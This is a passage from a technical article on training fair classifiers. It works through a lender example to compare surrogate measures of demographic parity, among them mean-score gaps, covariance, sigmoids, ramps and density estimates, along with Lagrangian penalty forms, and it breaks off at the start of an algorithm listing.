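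The solver's task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It is still much easier than the search for a tree, because the solver chooses labels and can ignore how the model works. Detassis and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, including one with 74,120 examples and a different constraint.

On the Adult dataset, with race as the protected attribute, the constraint capped DIDI at 20% of its level in the training labels. Changing fewer than 1% of the labels was enough to meet that limit. Training the network to reproduce the fair labels was harder. Over 15 rounds the violation nearly disappeared, but training accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.1%. A simpler variant, in which the solver does not use the network's predictions, met the limit on average with an accuracy of 86.5%, so alternating between solver and network seems to have brought no benefit on this dataset.

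Moving Targets does not guarantee that the trained network is fair. The labels satisfy the limit exactly, but the network may be unable to match them, and new applicants may differ from the training data. For the network trained on Adult, the measure of constraint violation was on average 1.55 times as high on test data as on training data.

There is also no general proof that the cycle converges. K. C. and Lee (2022), in *Iterative Supervised Learning for Regression with Constraints*, proved convergence for a close variant that predicts continuous quantities. Their proof assumes that the permitted outputs and the outputs the model can produce each form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two members is also in the set. Yes-or-no labels don't meet this condition, because there is no label halfway between "approve" and "refuse", and the outputs a neural network can produce generally don't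 meet it either.

Fioretto and colleagues trained with the gap between the groups' average scores in place of the exact index, so they could keep the neural network and a single run of gradient descent.

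## Matching average scores between groups

Fioretto and colleagues call their surrogate expectation matching. It requires both groups to have the same expected score, which on a dataset is simply the average over a group's members. Training therefore tries to bring the following quantity, the mean-score gap, to zero:

mean-score gap = | (sum of scores in A ÷ people in A) − (sum of scores in B ÷ people in B) |

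This has the same form as the DT index, except that an applicant who scores 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an approval instead of a whole one. The general idea is older than the 2020 paper. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) credits Madras and colleagues with a relaxed measure of demographic parity in 2018.

### Whose scores the gradient moves

A network with a sigmoid output first computes a number z for each person, which can be any size, and then turns it into the score s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). The slope of s with respect to z is s(1 − s). If group A has the higher average, the slope of the mean-score gap with respect to one of the network's weights is

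average over A of [s(1 − s) × slope of z] − average over B of [s(1 − s) × slope of z]

where the slope of z is also taken with respect to that weight. Gradient descent on the gap pushes scores in A down and scores in B up. If B has the higher average, the signs reverse.

The factor s(1 − s) determines how hard the gap pushes on each person's z:

| Score | s(1 − s) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.24 |
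| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Someone who scores 0.5 gets about 25 times the push of someone who scores 0.99. This helps because predictions near the threshold are the easiest to change. But the push is the same on both sides of the threshold. A member of group B who scores 0.55 is already approved, so raising that score narrows the mean-score gap without affecting the index.

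The push also depends on group size, because each average divides by the number of people in the group. For the lender with 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, a member of B gets 1.5 times the push of a member of A with the same score.

The formula doesn't include the true label, whereas the slope of cross-entropy with respect to z is s − label. If a member of group B scores 0.5, the mean-score gap pushes the score up whether they repaid or defaulted, while cross-entropy pushes it up if they repaid and down if they defaulted. If someone in group B repaid but the network scores them 0.01, cross-entropy pushes the score up strongly (a slope of −0.99), while the mean-score gap barely pushes it. The surrogate therefore does little directly for people whom the network confidently and wrongly rejects.

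These are only the direct pushes. Everyone's score depends on the same weights, so an update that raises one person's score also moves other people's. The example with ten applicants is an extreme case, because its network has a single weight b, which it adds to everyone's z. At b = 0, the average scores are 0.651 in A and 0.468 in B, and the mean-score gap has a slope of −0.022 with respect to b, so gradient descent would raise b and narrow the gap. The slope is small because raising b raises the scores in both groups, and B's average rises only slightly faster.

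At b = 0.95, where the index is zero, the mean-score gap is 0.144 and still falling. Minimizing the gap alone would push b past 1, and the index would return to 0.2.

### Decisions drawn at random

The mean-score gap would match the index exactly if the lender approved each person at random with probability equal to their score, so that someone who scores 0.7 had a 0.7 probability of approval. A group's expected number of approvals would be the sum of its scores, so its expected positive rate would be its average score. The difference between the two groups' expected positive rates would be the mean-score gap.

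If two groups of 600 and 400 people have the same mean score, their actual positive rates can still differ in any one round of draws. The difference has a standard deviation of at most about 3 percentage points.

*Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (2016) makes the same argument for a ramp, a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. The smoothed rates are approximate if the classifier uses a threshold, but exact if it predicts positive at random with the probability given by the ramp. The paper notes that classifiers with a threshold still seem to work better in practice.

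One reason to prefer a threshold is accuracy. If 80% of the people who score 0.8 repay, approving all of them is wrong 20% of the time. Approving a random 80% of them is wrong 32% of the time, because the lender refuses some repayers and still approves some defaulters.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a random classifier. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) give the example of a random spam filter that stops 99% of spam. A spammer could get past it by sending hundreds of copies. An applicant who scores 0.2 and applies five times would have a 67% chance of at least one approval. Cotter et al. add that practitioners may object to random decisions on ethical grounds or find them hard to debug, although people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust how it works.

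Cotter and colleagues also studied a compromise called hashing. The program computes a random-looking number from each person's features and uses it as that person's threshold. People with the same features always get the same decision, but over a large group the positive rate stays close to the average score. The drawback is that two people with nearly identical features can have very different thresholds.

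The experiments replaced random mixtures of classifiers with deterministic versions and measured how much this changed the gap between the groups' true positive rates. On data about law students, an ordinary threshold changed the gap by as much as 0.11 on test data, compared with 0.03 for hashing. On two other datasets, the threshold changed it by at most 0.03. So a threshold can undo much of what training achieved on average scores, but it doesn't always.

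### Where a threshold breaks the match

Suppose all ten people in group A score 0.55, while in group B five people score 0.95 and five score 0.15. Both groups average 0.55, so the mean-score gap is zero and the surrogate does not push the model to change during training. But with a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves everyone in A and half of B, so the DT index is 0.5.

This could happen if the lender knew little about group A, perhaps because its members had short credit histories. The network could not tell them apart, so it would give them all a score near the group's base rate. Here that helps group A, but it could just as easily hurt them. If everyone in A scored 0.45, while half of B scored 0.85 and half 0.05, the averages would again be equal, and the lender would refuse all of group A.

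The mean-score gap can also be large when the index is zero. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and half 0.4, while half of group B scores 0.6 and half 0.1. The lender approves half of each group, so the index is zero. But the average scores are 0.65 and 0.35, so the mean-score gap is 0.30.

In this case the surrogate pushes hardest on the people in A who score 0.4 and the people in B who score 0.6, and it pushes both sets of scores away from the threshold. If gradient descent could adjust each person's z separately and followed only the mean-score gap, each group would end up with half its members near 0.82 and half near 0.18, and no decision would change. In a real network, training would make the scores somewhat less accurate in order to close the mean-score gap, even though the decisions already showed no disparity.

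### A bound on the difference

With a threshold of 0.5, the distance between a score s and its prediction is min(s, 1 − s). A score of 0.9 gives a prediction of 1, which is 0.1 away, and a score of 0.2 gives a prediction of 0, which is 0.2 away.

A group's positive rate is the average of its predictions, so it can differ from the group's average score by at most the average of these distances. Cotter and colleagues proved this step for a wide class of rates. The DT index compares two groups, and in the worst case their errors add up:

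difference between DT index and mean-score gap ≤ average of min(s, 1 − s) over A + average of min(s, 1 − s) over B

| Scores in A | Scores in B | Mean-score gap | DT index | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.55 | half 0.95, half 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| half 0.9, half 0.4 | half 0.6, half 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| all 0.51 | all 0.49 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
| half 0.98, half 0.02 | all 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

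Confident scores therefore make the surrogate tight, but they aren't necessary, because errors can cancel between groups. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, write the exact discrepancy, before taking absolute values, as the average of (prediction − score) in one group minus the same average in the other. If thresholding raises both groups' rates by the same amount, the surrogate is exact however uncertain the scores are.

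If every score is within γ of 0 or 1, the bound is 2γ. Yao and colleagues and Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, each give a smaller bound for this case, but both fail on a simple example. If everyone in A scores 0.9 and everyone in B scores 0.1, then γ is 0.1, the mean-score gap is 0.8 and the index is 1. Khatti and colleagues' formula (the gap plus γ) would cap the index at 0.9, and Yao and colleagues' (half the gap plus γ) would cap it at 0.5.

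How much the bound helps depends on how predictable the outcome is. If a score s is an accurate probability of repayment, min(s, 1 − s) is the chance that the thresholded prediction is wrong, and its average is the group's expected error rate. The lender's network misclassifies about 23% of group A and 30% of group B. If its scores were accurate probabilities, the bound would be about 0.53, which is too loose to help control an index of 0.20. A network can also be confident without being accurate, for example when it overfits its training data. The bound would then be small on the training data even if the predictions were poor.

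There is some evidence that scores on real data are often not confident. Yao and colleagues plotted people's distances from the decision boundary on three standard datasets (Adult, COMPAS and Bank) and found that most people were close to it. They used a logistic classifier, but a neural network might spread the scores more widely.

Khatti and colleagues tested whether limits on a surrogate also hold for the classifier's decisions. They trained networks on the Adult dataset and a law-school dataset, and required one group's average surrogate value to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's, as in the four-fifths rule. When they used an ordinary sigmoid as the surrogate, the ratio of actual positive rates was far below the required fraction.

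That result probably makes the mean-score gap look worse than it is. Their networks already ended in a sigmoid, and the surrogate applied a second sigmoid to the score minus the threshold. If the threshold was the usual 0.5, the surrogate's values had to fall between 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio of two such averages can't be lower than about 0.61, so any required minimum ratio below that had no effect on training. A much steeper sigmoid removed most of the mismatch.

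If the scores are accurate probabilities within each group, a group's average score equals its base rate. The lender's base rates are 70% in A and 60% in B, so accurate scores would differ by 0.10 on average. Closing that gap means making the scores systematically too low in A, too high in B, or both, and the lender could then no longer read them as chances of repayment. The DT index does not require this, because a lender can equalise positive rates by choosing thresholds, without changing the scores.

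### Which network the constraint binds

Fioretto and colleagues describe a common network trained on everyone and a separate network for each group, trained only on that group's members. The objective adds up the three losses. The constraint for expectation matching compares the average score of network A on group A with the average score of network B on group B, and leaves out the common network.

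If the three networks have separate weights, the problem splits into two unrelated parts:

1. Minimise the loss of the common network.
2. Minimise the losses of networks A and B, subject to equal average scores.

The first part is ordinary training with no fairness constraint. A lender that used the common network would get no benefit from the other two.

The January 2020 version tied the group networks to the common network. If each group network only had to match the common network's overall average score, the common network could still be unfair. Suppose the common network's scores average 0.60 for the 600 people in group A and 0.40 for the 400 in group B, which makes the overall average 0.52. Networks A and B can satisfy the constraint by each averaging 0.52 on their own groups, while the common network keeps its 0.20 gap between the groups' average scores.

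It is unclear which network produced the published fairness results. It is very unlikely to have been an unconstrained common network, because the classifier that Fioretto and colleagues tested had a much lower DT index than their unconstrained baseline on two of the three datasets. Their general algorithm updates a single set of weights and applies constraints to subsets of the data, which suggests that "network A" and "network B" may be the same network applied to different people. If so, the constraint limits the gap between the groups' mean scores in the network that makes the decisions. Using one network is the most natural way to implement the method, but the printed formulas give each network its own weights.

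A lender that deployed a separate network for each group would have to look up each applicant's group to decide which network to use. Two applicants with identical finances but in different groups could then get scores of 0.55 and 0.45. That would be disparate treatment, which the method was presented as reducing.

Separate networks can also hide what amounts to separate thresholds. Suppose networks A and B start identical, and training then adds 0.405 to every z in network B. A member of group B now needs an original score of only 0.4 to reach 0.5. The decisions are the same as if the lender had kept a single network and lowered group B's threshold to 0.4.

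Separate networks can make sense when the same feature has different implications in different groups, because a shared network without the protected attribute can't fully adapt to those differences. But each separate network is trained on fewer people, 400 for group B, and the legal and ethical objection remains.

### One network that does not see the group

In *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning*, Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2020) train one network whose input leaves out the protected attribute. The training program uses the attribute only to sort people into groups and compute the groups' average scores, so the lender doesn't need to know an applicant's group after training.

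Their constraint also has a slightly different form, requiring each group's average output to equal the average over the whole population rather than the other groups' averages. For the lender, average scores of 0.60 and 0.40 give an overall average of 0.52, so the violations are 0.08 for group A and 0.12 for group B. With two groups, the violations always add up to the mean-score gap, here 0.20, so weighting them equally gives the same penalty as before. With five groups, this form needs five constraints, while comparing every pair would need ten.

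Tran and colleagues define the classifier's output as 0 or 1, which would make these averages positive rates. But they also use the output's gradient, so during training the averages are presumably of scores, and applying a threshold to those scores can still break the match with the DT index.

A network that doesn't take the group as an input has to close the mean-score gap through other features. If the lender's network used only the postcode, it could close the gap only by giving everyone the same score. With more features, it could keep some of the difference between north and south and compensate by, for example, raising the scores of people with a feature that is common in group B. That feature doesn't have to help predict repayment. The network would then favour group B through a proxy, although it would still give people with identical features the same score.

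Tran and colleagues added random noise while training their networks. This technique, called differential privacy, limits what anyone can learn about one person's protected attribute from the finished network. Switching from an ordinary network to theirs still reduced the demographic-parity violation from 0.181 to 0.019 on census incomes and from 0.299 to 0.126 on bank marketing data, but only from 0.121 to 0.098 on COMPAS. It also reduced accuracy on all three datasets. The noise probably accounts for part of the remaining violation, which generally shrank as they weakened the privacy guarantee.

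Tran and colleagues were partly responding to a legal problem. They say US law prevents the use of racial identifiers even in developing models for consumer lending or credit scoring. If so, leaving race out of the network's input is not enough to comply when training still uses it. Adding noise protects the people in the data, but the lender has still used their race to build the model.

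## Other differentiable substitutes for the index

Average scores are one of several smooth stand-ins for positive rates, and most of the others have the same form. The network computes a number z for each person, and the prediction is positive when z is above 0. A surrogate replaces the jump from 0 to 1 at that point with a function φ that has a usable slope:

surrogate gap = average of φ(z) over A − average of φ(z) over B

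If φ is the sigmoid σ, the size of this gap is the mean-score gap. The ten applicants from the earlier example show how other choices of φ behave. At b = 0 their z values are 2.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −1.0 in group A, and 1.2, 0.5, −0.1, −0.9 and −1.5 in group B. The network approves four of five in A and two of five in B.

| Substitute | φ(z) | Gap | Gap if B's top z is 5.7 | Slope in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
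| Exact step | 1 above 0, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Linear (covariance) | z | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | σ(z) | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Steep sigmoid | σ(10z) | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.37 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | tanh(3 × max(0, z)) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Ramp | z from 0 to 1, flat outside | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Density estimate | Φ((σ(z) − 0.5) ÷ 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the fourth column, one z in group B rises from 1.2 to 5.7. That applicant was already approved, so the index doesn't change. The last column is for the original ten and gives the slope with respect to b, the weight the network adds to everyone's z. Gradient descent raises b if the slope is negative and lowers it if positive.

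### Covariance with the decision score

The linear substitute uses z itself. It usually appears as a covariance between z and group membership g, coded 1 for A and 0 for B:

covariance = average of (g − average g) × z = (share in A) × (share in B) × (mean z in A − mean z in B)

For the ten applicants this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.225. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) credits Zafar and colleagues (2017) with the constraint. It is attractive because it keeps the training problem convex for a linear classifier, so any minimum the program finds is the best one.

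The covariance's gradient with respect to an individual's z never vanishes, because it doesn't depend on how far z is from the threshold. This is also its weakness, since in the table one approved applicant with a very high z brings the covariance to zero while the index stays at 0.40.

The covariance also does not depend on b. Raising b adds the same amount to everyone's z, which raises both means equally, as Lohaus and colleagues prove for any classifier with an intercept. In the ten-applicant network, raising b to 0.95 lowers the index from 0.4 to 0 but leaves the covariance at 0.225.

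To see how much this matters on real data, Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets, ten times each, and demanded a covariance of exactly zero. They used a linear classifier and a more flexible one that can draw curved boundaries (an rbf kernel), and measured both the relaxed gap and the exact index on test data. These are some of the results:

| Dataset, classifier | Method | Difference in mean z | DT index | Error |
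|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | No constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 16% |
| | Covariance | 0.02 | 0.21 | 16% |
| | SearchFair | 0.42 | 0.02 | 19% |
| Adult, flexible | No constraint | 0.52 | 0.21 | 18% |
| | Covariance | 0.02 | 0.20 | 18% |
| | SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.01 | 24% |
| Communities and Crime, flexible | No constraint | 2.64 | 0.67 | 14% |
| | Covariance | 0.22 | 0.45 | 20% |
| | SearchFair | 0.06 | 0.02 | 32% |

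On CelebA, where the task is to predict from descriptions of celebrity photographs whether the person is smiling, the constraint removed nearly all of the difference in means but reduced the index by only a sixth. On Adult, it barely reduced the index. Linear classifiers under the same constraint reached an index of zero on Adult, but their error was 24%, the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

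Lohaus and colleagues argue that flexible classifiers fail because they can satisfy the covariance constraint by moving a few people's z a long way, which changes few predictions. In their tests, the strength of the complexity penalty affected the index more than the fairness limit did. Choosing the other settings with fairness in mind made the covariance constraint work on most datasets, though not for linear classifiers on CelebA.

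SearchFair adds a convex surrogate for the index to the loss, with a weight λ, and uses the exact index to choose λ. A small λ leaves one group ahead, and a large λ usually puts the other ahead. The program halves the interval between these two values ten times and keeps the fairer of the two classifiers at its ends. Under the conditions of SearchFair's proof, the index changes continuously with λ, so it is zero somewhere in that interval. The proof requires a strongly convex training problem, which a neural network does not have. Reaching parity also reduced SearchFair's accuracy, and its classifier on the Adult dataset gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

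### Penalties that run away

In *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) found a worse problem with unbounded surrogates. Their penalty keeps its sign, so it keeps falling after the surrogate gap passes zero. They allow this because the index may still be large when the linear gap is zero, and bringing the index to zero may require pushing the surrogate below zero.

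Suppose 60 of the lender's 600 applicants in group A have some flag in their records, and 8 of the 400 in group B do. Of these 68 people, 48 repaid. Lowering the flag's weight by 1 lowers z by 1 for all of them, which changes the linear gap by −(0.10 − 0.02) = −0.08. Once their z values are very negative, the cross-entropy of each repayer rises by about 1 per step, while that of the defaulters hardly changes. The average loss over 1,000 people therefore rises by 0.048. The threshold for the penalty's weight is

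λ* = 0.048 ÷ 0.08 = 0.6

Above 0.6, each further reduction in the weight lowers the penalty term by more than it raises the loss, so the weight decreases without bound. Each feature has its own threshold, and training breaks down above the lowest one.

On the Adult dataset, an indicator for work in protective services gave a threshold of about 0.066. Only 4% of people have that occupation, so the damage barely shows in a plot of accuracy, but the predicted probabilities for those people become absurd. Neural networks are more vulnerable to this failure because they can learn a feature with a low threshold. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a large image network on CelebA from scratch, the linear surrogate failed almost immediately, with an average log-likelihood 1,000 times worse than those of competing methods. Networks that started from pretrained weights were less affected.

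An absolute value prevents this failure because loss plus a multiple of |gap| can't fall below zero. The method of Fioretto and colleagues uses an absolute value, and its scores are also bounded.

Bendekgey and Sudderth propose three remedies. One is the sigmoid, whose gap cannot go below −1. Another, the log-sigmoid difference, builds the penalty from the same logarithms as cross-entropy, so the penalty only changes the weight of each person's loss. For small λ, the weights are the same as in the method of Agarwal and colleagues. When a larger λ makes a weight negative, Agarwal and colleagues switch the label, but Bendekgey and Sudderth keep the negative weight. Their loss is therefore not guaranteed to be bounded, although they never saw this surrogate break down in their experiments.

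Their third remedy is an upper bound on the index. If A has the higher positive rate, the index equals A's approval rate plus B's refusal rate minus 1, and the log-sigmoid sum replaces each step with a smooth curve that is never below it:

bound = average over A of log₂(1 + e^z) + average over B of log₂(1 + e^−z) − 1

The guarantee is valid but loose. For the ten applicants, the bound is 2.07, although no index can exceed 1. If a network gave everyone the same score, its index would be zero, but the bound would still be at least 1. Bendekgey and Sudderth raise λ until the exact index is small enough, rather than choosing a limit on the bound.

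On a synthetic dataset, the linear surrogate and the log-sigmoid sum both reached a gap of 0.03 with 74% accuracy. When Bendekgey and Sudderth added one extreme, correctly classified point to group B, the linear surrogate's accuracy fell to 53%, while the log-sigmoid sum's did not change. But in the deep-learning experiments, the log-sigmoid sum gave worse probability estimates, probably because it penalises confident scores, and the sigmoid was slightly less accurate on large datasets.

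### Large margins and balanced surrogates

Yao and colleagues counted people with extreme z values, those unusually far from the decision boundary, in the test sets of three standard datasets. These "large-margin points" made up 7.61% of Adult, 5.12% of COMPAS and 0.82% of Bank, and almost all had positive predictions. With a linear surrogate, these few people can dominate a group's average, and the average varies more from one sample to the next.

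Yao and colleagues propose two fixes. The first is the steeper sigmoid σ(wz), where the user chooses w. In their tests with linear classifiers, it gave lower indices and more stable results than the unbounded surrogates.

The second, balanced surrogates, multiplies φ in group B by a factor that makes the surrogate gap equal the exact index for the current classifier. For the ten applicants with an ordinary sigmoid, the average scores are 0.651 and 0.468, so the factor must satisfy

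0.651 − factor × 0.468 = 0.40

and is about 0.54. The program trains with that factor, recalculates it for the new classifier and repeats until it settles. Nothing guarantees a sensible value. For the linear surrogate, the means are 0.74 and −0.16, and the same equation gives −2.1. Yao and colleagues treat a negative factor as meaningless and return to the unadjusted surrogate. Balancing improved fairness for the unbounded surrogates in their experiments but sometimes made the sigmoids slightly worse, which makes sense given how much less there was to correct.

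### Steps that ignore the refused

Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. They apply it only to positive z:

φ(z) = tanh(c × max(0, z))

As c grows, this approaches the exact step for every z. It is a good approximation even at c = 3, where the ten applicants' gap is 0.38.

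*SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) uses a ramp that is 0 up to z = 0, rises linearly to 1 at a chosen width, and stays at 1 after that. The ramp is meant to replace the hinge, max(0, 1 + z), a standard convex substitute for the step in classification losses. The hinge works in a loss because it gives an upper bound on the number of mistakes. But a fairness gap is the difference between two rates, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give a bound on that difference. For the ten applicants, the hinge gap is 0.80, twice the index.

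Kim and colleagues prove that SLIDE is "fairness-consistent", meaning that as the dataset grows, the probability that the classifier's true gap exceeds the chosen limit by more than any fixed tolerance goes to zero. This requires the width of the ramp to shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. They prefer the largest width the theory permits, because a narrow ramp is harder to train with. They report that SLIDE did at least as well as the existing surrogates on benchmark datasets.

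Both functions are flat below zero, so they give no direct gradient to the score of anyone the network refuses. Neither raises the score of the group B applicant at z = −0.1, who is the easiest to approve. They mostly lower the scores of approved members of A. With the ramp, gradient descent on the gap alone would lower b from 0 to −0.2 and stall there. The surrogate gap would fall from 0.34 to 0.30, but the index would stay at 0.40. A real network has other weights, so raising the scores of approved members of B can also raise those of refused applicants who resemble them. Still, a sigmoid centred on the threshold seems the better choice for a lender that wants to approve more of group B.

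A narrower ramp has the opposite problem. None of the ten applicants has a z between 0 and 0.25, so a ramp of width 0.25 matches the index exactly and gives a gap of 0.40. But its gradient is zero for every applicant.

### Density estimates of the positive rate

Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, start from statistics. A kernel density estimate replaces each score s with a small bell curve centred on s, and adds up the curves to estimate how the scores are distributed. The estimated positive rate is the area above the threshold:

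estimated positive rate = average over the group of Φ((s − 0.5) ÷ h)

The bandwidth h sets the width of the curves. Someone who scores 0.6 counts as 0.84 of an approval if h is 0.1, and as almost exactly 1 if h is 0.01. The gradient weights each person by the height of the bell curve at the threshold, so people whose scores are more than two or three bandwidths from the threshold contribute little to it.

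This formula is another smooth step, with steepness 1/h, so Cho and colleagues overstate the difference when they present it as a direct computation of the fairness measure that needs no proxy. At h = 0.1 it gives 0.30 for the ten applicants, which is closer to the index than the plain sigmoid's value but still a quarter too low. They also compute the area with a shortcut formula that is inaccurate at the threshold, where it gives 0.30 instead of 0.50.

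Their evidence that the bandwidth hardly matters is weaker than it looks. They drew 10,000 values from a normal distribution centred on 0.5 and estimated the share above 0.5. Bandwidths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave 0.5055, 0.5083 and 0.5091, all close to the true 0.5. But the threshold was at the centre of a symmetric distribution, where smoothing moves equal amounts across it in both directions. Skewed scores, or two groups with differently shaped score distributions, would be a harder test.

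With small neural networks, the method had the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity on COMPAS among those Cho and colleagues compared. On Adult it was about level with Agarwal and colleagues' method, which took much longer because it trains repeatedly. On synthetic data, the covariance method's violation stayed above a certain level however heavily Cho and colleagues weighted its penalty.

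### The price of a steeper step

All the bounded surrogates have a setting that can bring them closer to the exact step: w for the sigmoid, c for the hyperbolic tangent, the ramp's width and the bandwidth. Adjusting it that way also leaves most people with little or no gradient. For σ(wz), the derivative with respect to one person's z is w × σ(wz) × (1 − σ(wz)), before dividing by group size.

| w | Surrogate gap | Push at z = −0.1 | Push at z = 0.5 | Share of all pushes on the applicant at −0.1 |
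|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.07 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.005 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

At w = 10 the gradient is concentrated on the one person whose decision is easiest to change, which is useful. By w = 100 the surrogate is nearly as accurate as the index, but even that person receives almost no gradient, so gradient descent works little better than it would with the index itself.

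Padh et al. and Yao et al. warn about this. Yao et al. add that a moderate w may be enough, since a few people near the threshold can distort a group's rate by no more than their share of the group.

Khatti and colleagues disagree that steepness is a problem in practice. They multiplied the distance between score and threshold by 50 and found that larger multipliers improved their results without making training harder. With that multiplier and a threshold of 0.5, nearly all the surrogate's gradient comes from people who score between about 0.38 and 0.62. Their setting was favourable because their main experiments computed every update from the full training set (26,048 people for Adult), which probably always included some people in that range. A batch of 50 might contain very few such people, or none from the smaller group.

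### Strict limits

Khatti and colleagues also propose setting a hard limit on the surrogate instead of adding a penalty to the loss. They train with sequential quadratic optimisation, which approximates the loss by a quadratic function and the constraint by a linear function at each step, then solves that simpler problem to choose the next update.

Their preferred surrogate is a ramp with rounded corners, centred on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the ramp is not made steeper, it roughly equals the score, because it rises from 0 to 1 exactly as the score does. Their test of this version is therefore close to a test of matching average scores, although they limited the ratio of the two averages rather than the difference. The ratio of actual positive rates almost reached the required level, which is encouraging for Fioretto and colleagues' surrogate, at least on Adult and the law-school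 data.

A covariance limit could also reduce disparity in these experiments, but it was hard to know which limit would give a particular ratio of positive rates.

Khatti and colleagues also compared hard limits with fixed penalties. On the law-school data, tighter limits consistently reduced unfairness, but heavier penalties did not always do so, and penalties reduced accuracy more than limits did. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the penalty was applied to the squared difference in rates, while the limit was applied to their ratio. They did not test a multiplier that changes during training, so their results provide little evidence about that approach.

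### Matching whole distributions

All these methods aim at parity for one threshold. If two groups have the same distribution of scores, their positive rates are equal at every threshold, which would suit a lender whose threshold moves with the economy. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters*, call this strong demographic parity and measure the violation by the largest difference in positive rates at any threshold:

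violation = maximum over thresholds t of | share of A above t − share of B above t |

For the ten applicants, this is 0.40 for every b, including b = 0.95, where the DT index is zero. Adding the same amount to every z shifts both distributions equally, so the differences between them don't change.

The maximum is made of steps, so it has the same gradient problem as the index. The Wasserstein distance avoids this. For groups of equal size, a program computes it by sorting each group's scores, pairing them by rank, and averaging the absolute differences within pairs. In the earlier example, where everyone in A scores 0.55 and B is split between 0.95 and 0.15, the mean-score gap is zero but the distance is 0.40, because every pair differs by that amount. Gradient descent on the distance moves each score towards the score of the same rank in the other group, however far both are from the threshold.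 The distance has kinks where paired scores are equal, but no wide flat regions.

Full matching changes scores even where the changes don't affect a decision. He et al. argue that a school's clearest admissions and rejections cause little dispute, and that forcing the groups to match there reduces accuracy needlessly. They propose partial parity, which compares only a slice of each group, for example the people ranked between the top 20% and the top 40%. If the scores in those slices have the same distribution, any threshold that approves between 20% and 40% of A approves the same share of B. The lender can still adjust its threshold within this range, and scores outside the slice can differ.

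He and colleagues train with difference-of-convex constraints. A ramp of width 1, for example, is one convex function minus another:

ramp(z) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1)

The algorithm replaces the subtracted function with a straight line that touches it at the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem approximately, and repeats. The line is never above the function, so the simplified constraint is at least as strict as the original, and an exact solution to the convex problem would satisfy both. All the commonly used surrogates fit this scheme.

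Their theory bounds the work needed to get close to a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement within the constraints. Halving the tolerance multiplies that bound by 16. A stationary point may not be the best classifier. The proof also assumes that the model's gradient changes smoothly with its weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

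## The Lagrangian penalty and its multiplier

A surrogate gives the fairness gap a usable gradient, but it doesn't settle how heavily the gap should count against accuracy. Fioretto and colleagues add the gap to the loss and let a multiplier set its weight:

training loss = average cross-entropy + multiplier × | average score in A − average score in B |

If the lender's network has an average cross-entropy of 0.50 and average scores of 0.60 and 0.40 for the two groups, a multiplier of 0.4 gives a training loss of 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.58. The printed formula sums the cross-entropy over people instead of averaging it. This matters when comparing multipliers, because with 1,000 people the same multiplier would give the penalty a thousandth of the weight relative to the cross-entropy.

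### Signed gaps and violations

The textbook Lagrangian uses the signed value of a constraint. Let d be group A's average score minus group B's. To require d = 0, the textbook form adds λ × d to the loss, where the multiplier λ can be positive or negative. The violation form adds λ × |d| and keeps λ at zero or above. For an upper limit such as d ≤ 0.05, the textbook form adds λ × (d − 0.05), which lowers the loss when λ is positive and d is below 0.05. The violation form adds λ × max(0, d − 0.05), which is zero once the network meets the limit.

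Fioretto and colleagues chose the violation form because it gave better predictions in their experiments, even though it has a kink at zero. They report this when describing their power-grid and gas models, so it is weaker evidence about fairness.

A small example shows another advantage. Suppose the lowest cross-entropy the lender's network can reach at a given gap d is

0.50 + 2 × (d − 0.20)²

The loss is 0.50 if the gap d stays at 0.20 and 0.58 if it closes completely. Near zero, closing the gap further raises the loss by 0.8 per unit of gap, so the penalty must fall at least that fast for the gap to close. In the signed form, only a multiplier of 0.8 gives d = 0. A multiplier of 1.2 moves the minimum to d = −0.10, which puts group B ahead. In the violation form, any multiplier of 0.8 or more gives d = 0.

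The violation form also makes one of the paper's theoretical claims true, namely that the loss at the penalised solution never exceeds the loss at the constrained optimum. With the signed form, the claim fails at a multiplier of 1.2, where the loss is 0.68, well above the 0.58 at the constrained optimum.

### The algorithm line by line

The lender doesn't know in advance that 0.8 is enough. The Lagrangian dual framework starts from zero and raises the multiplier while a violation remains. Its algorithm for constraints that link several predictions has eight lines:

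1. Set the multiplier λ of every constraint on single predictions to 0.
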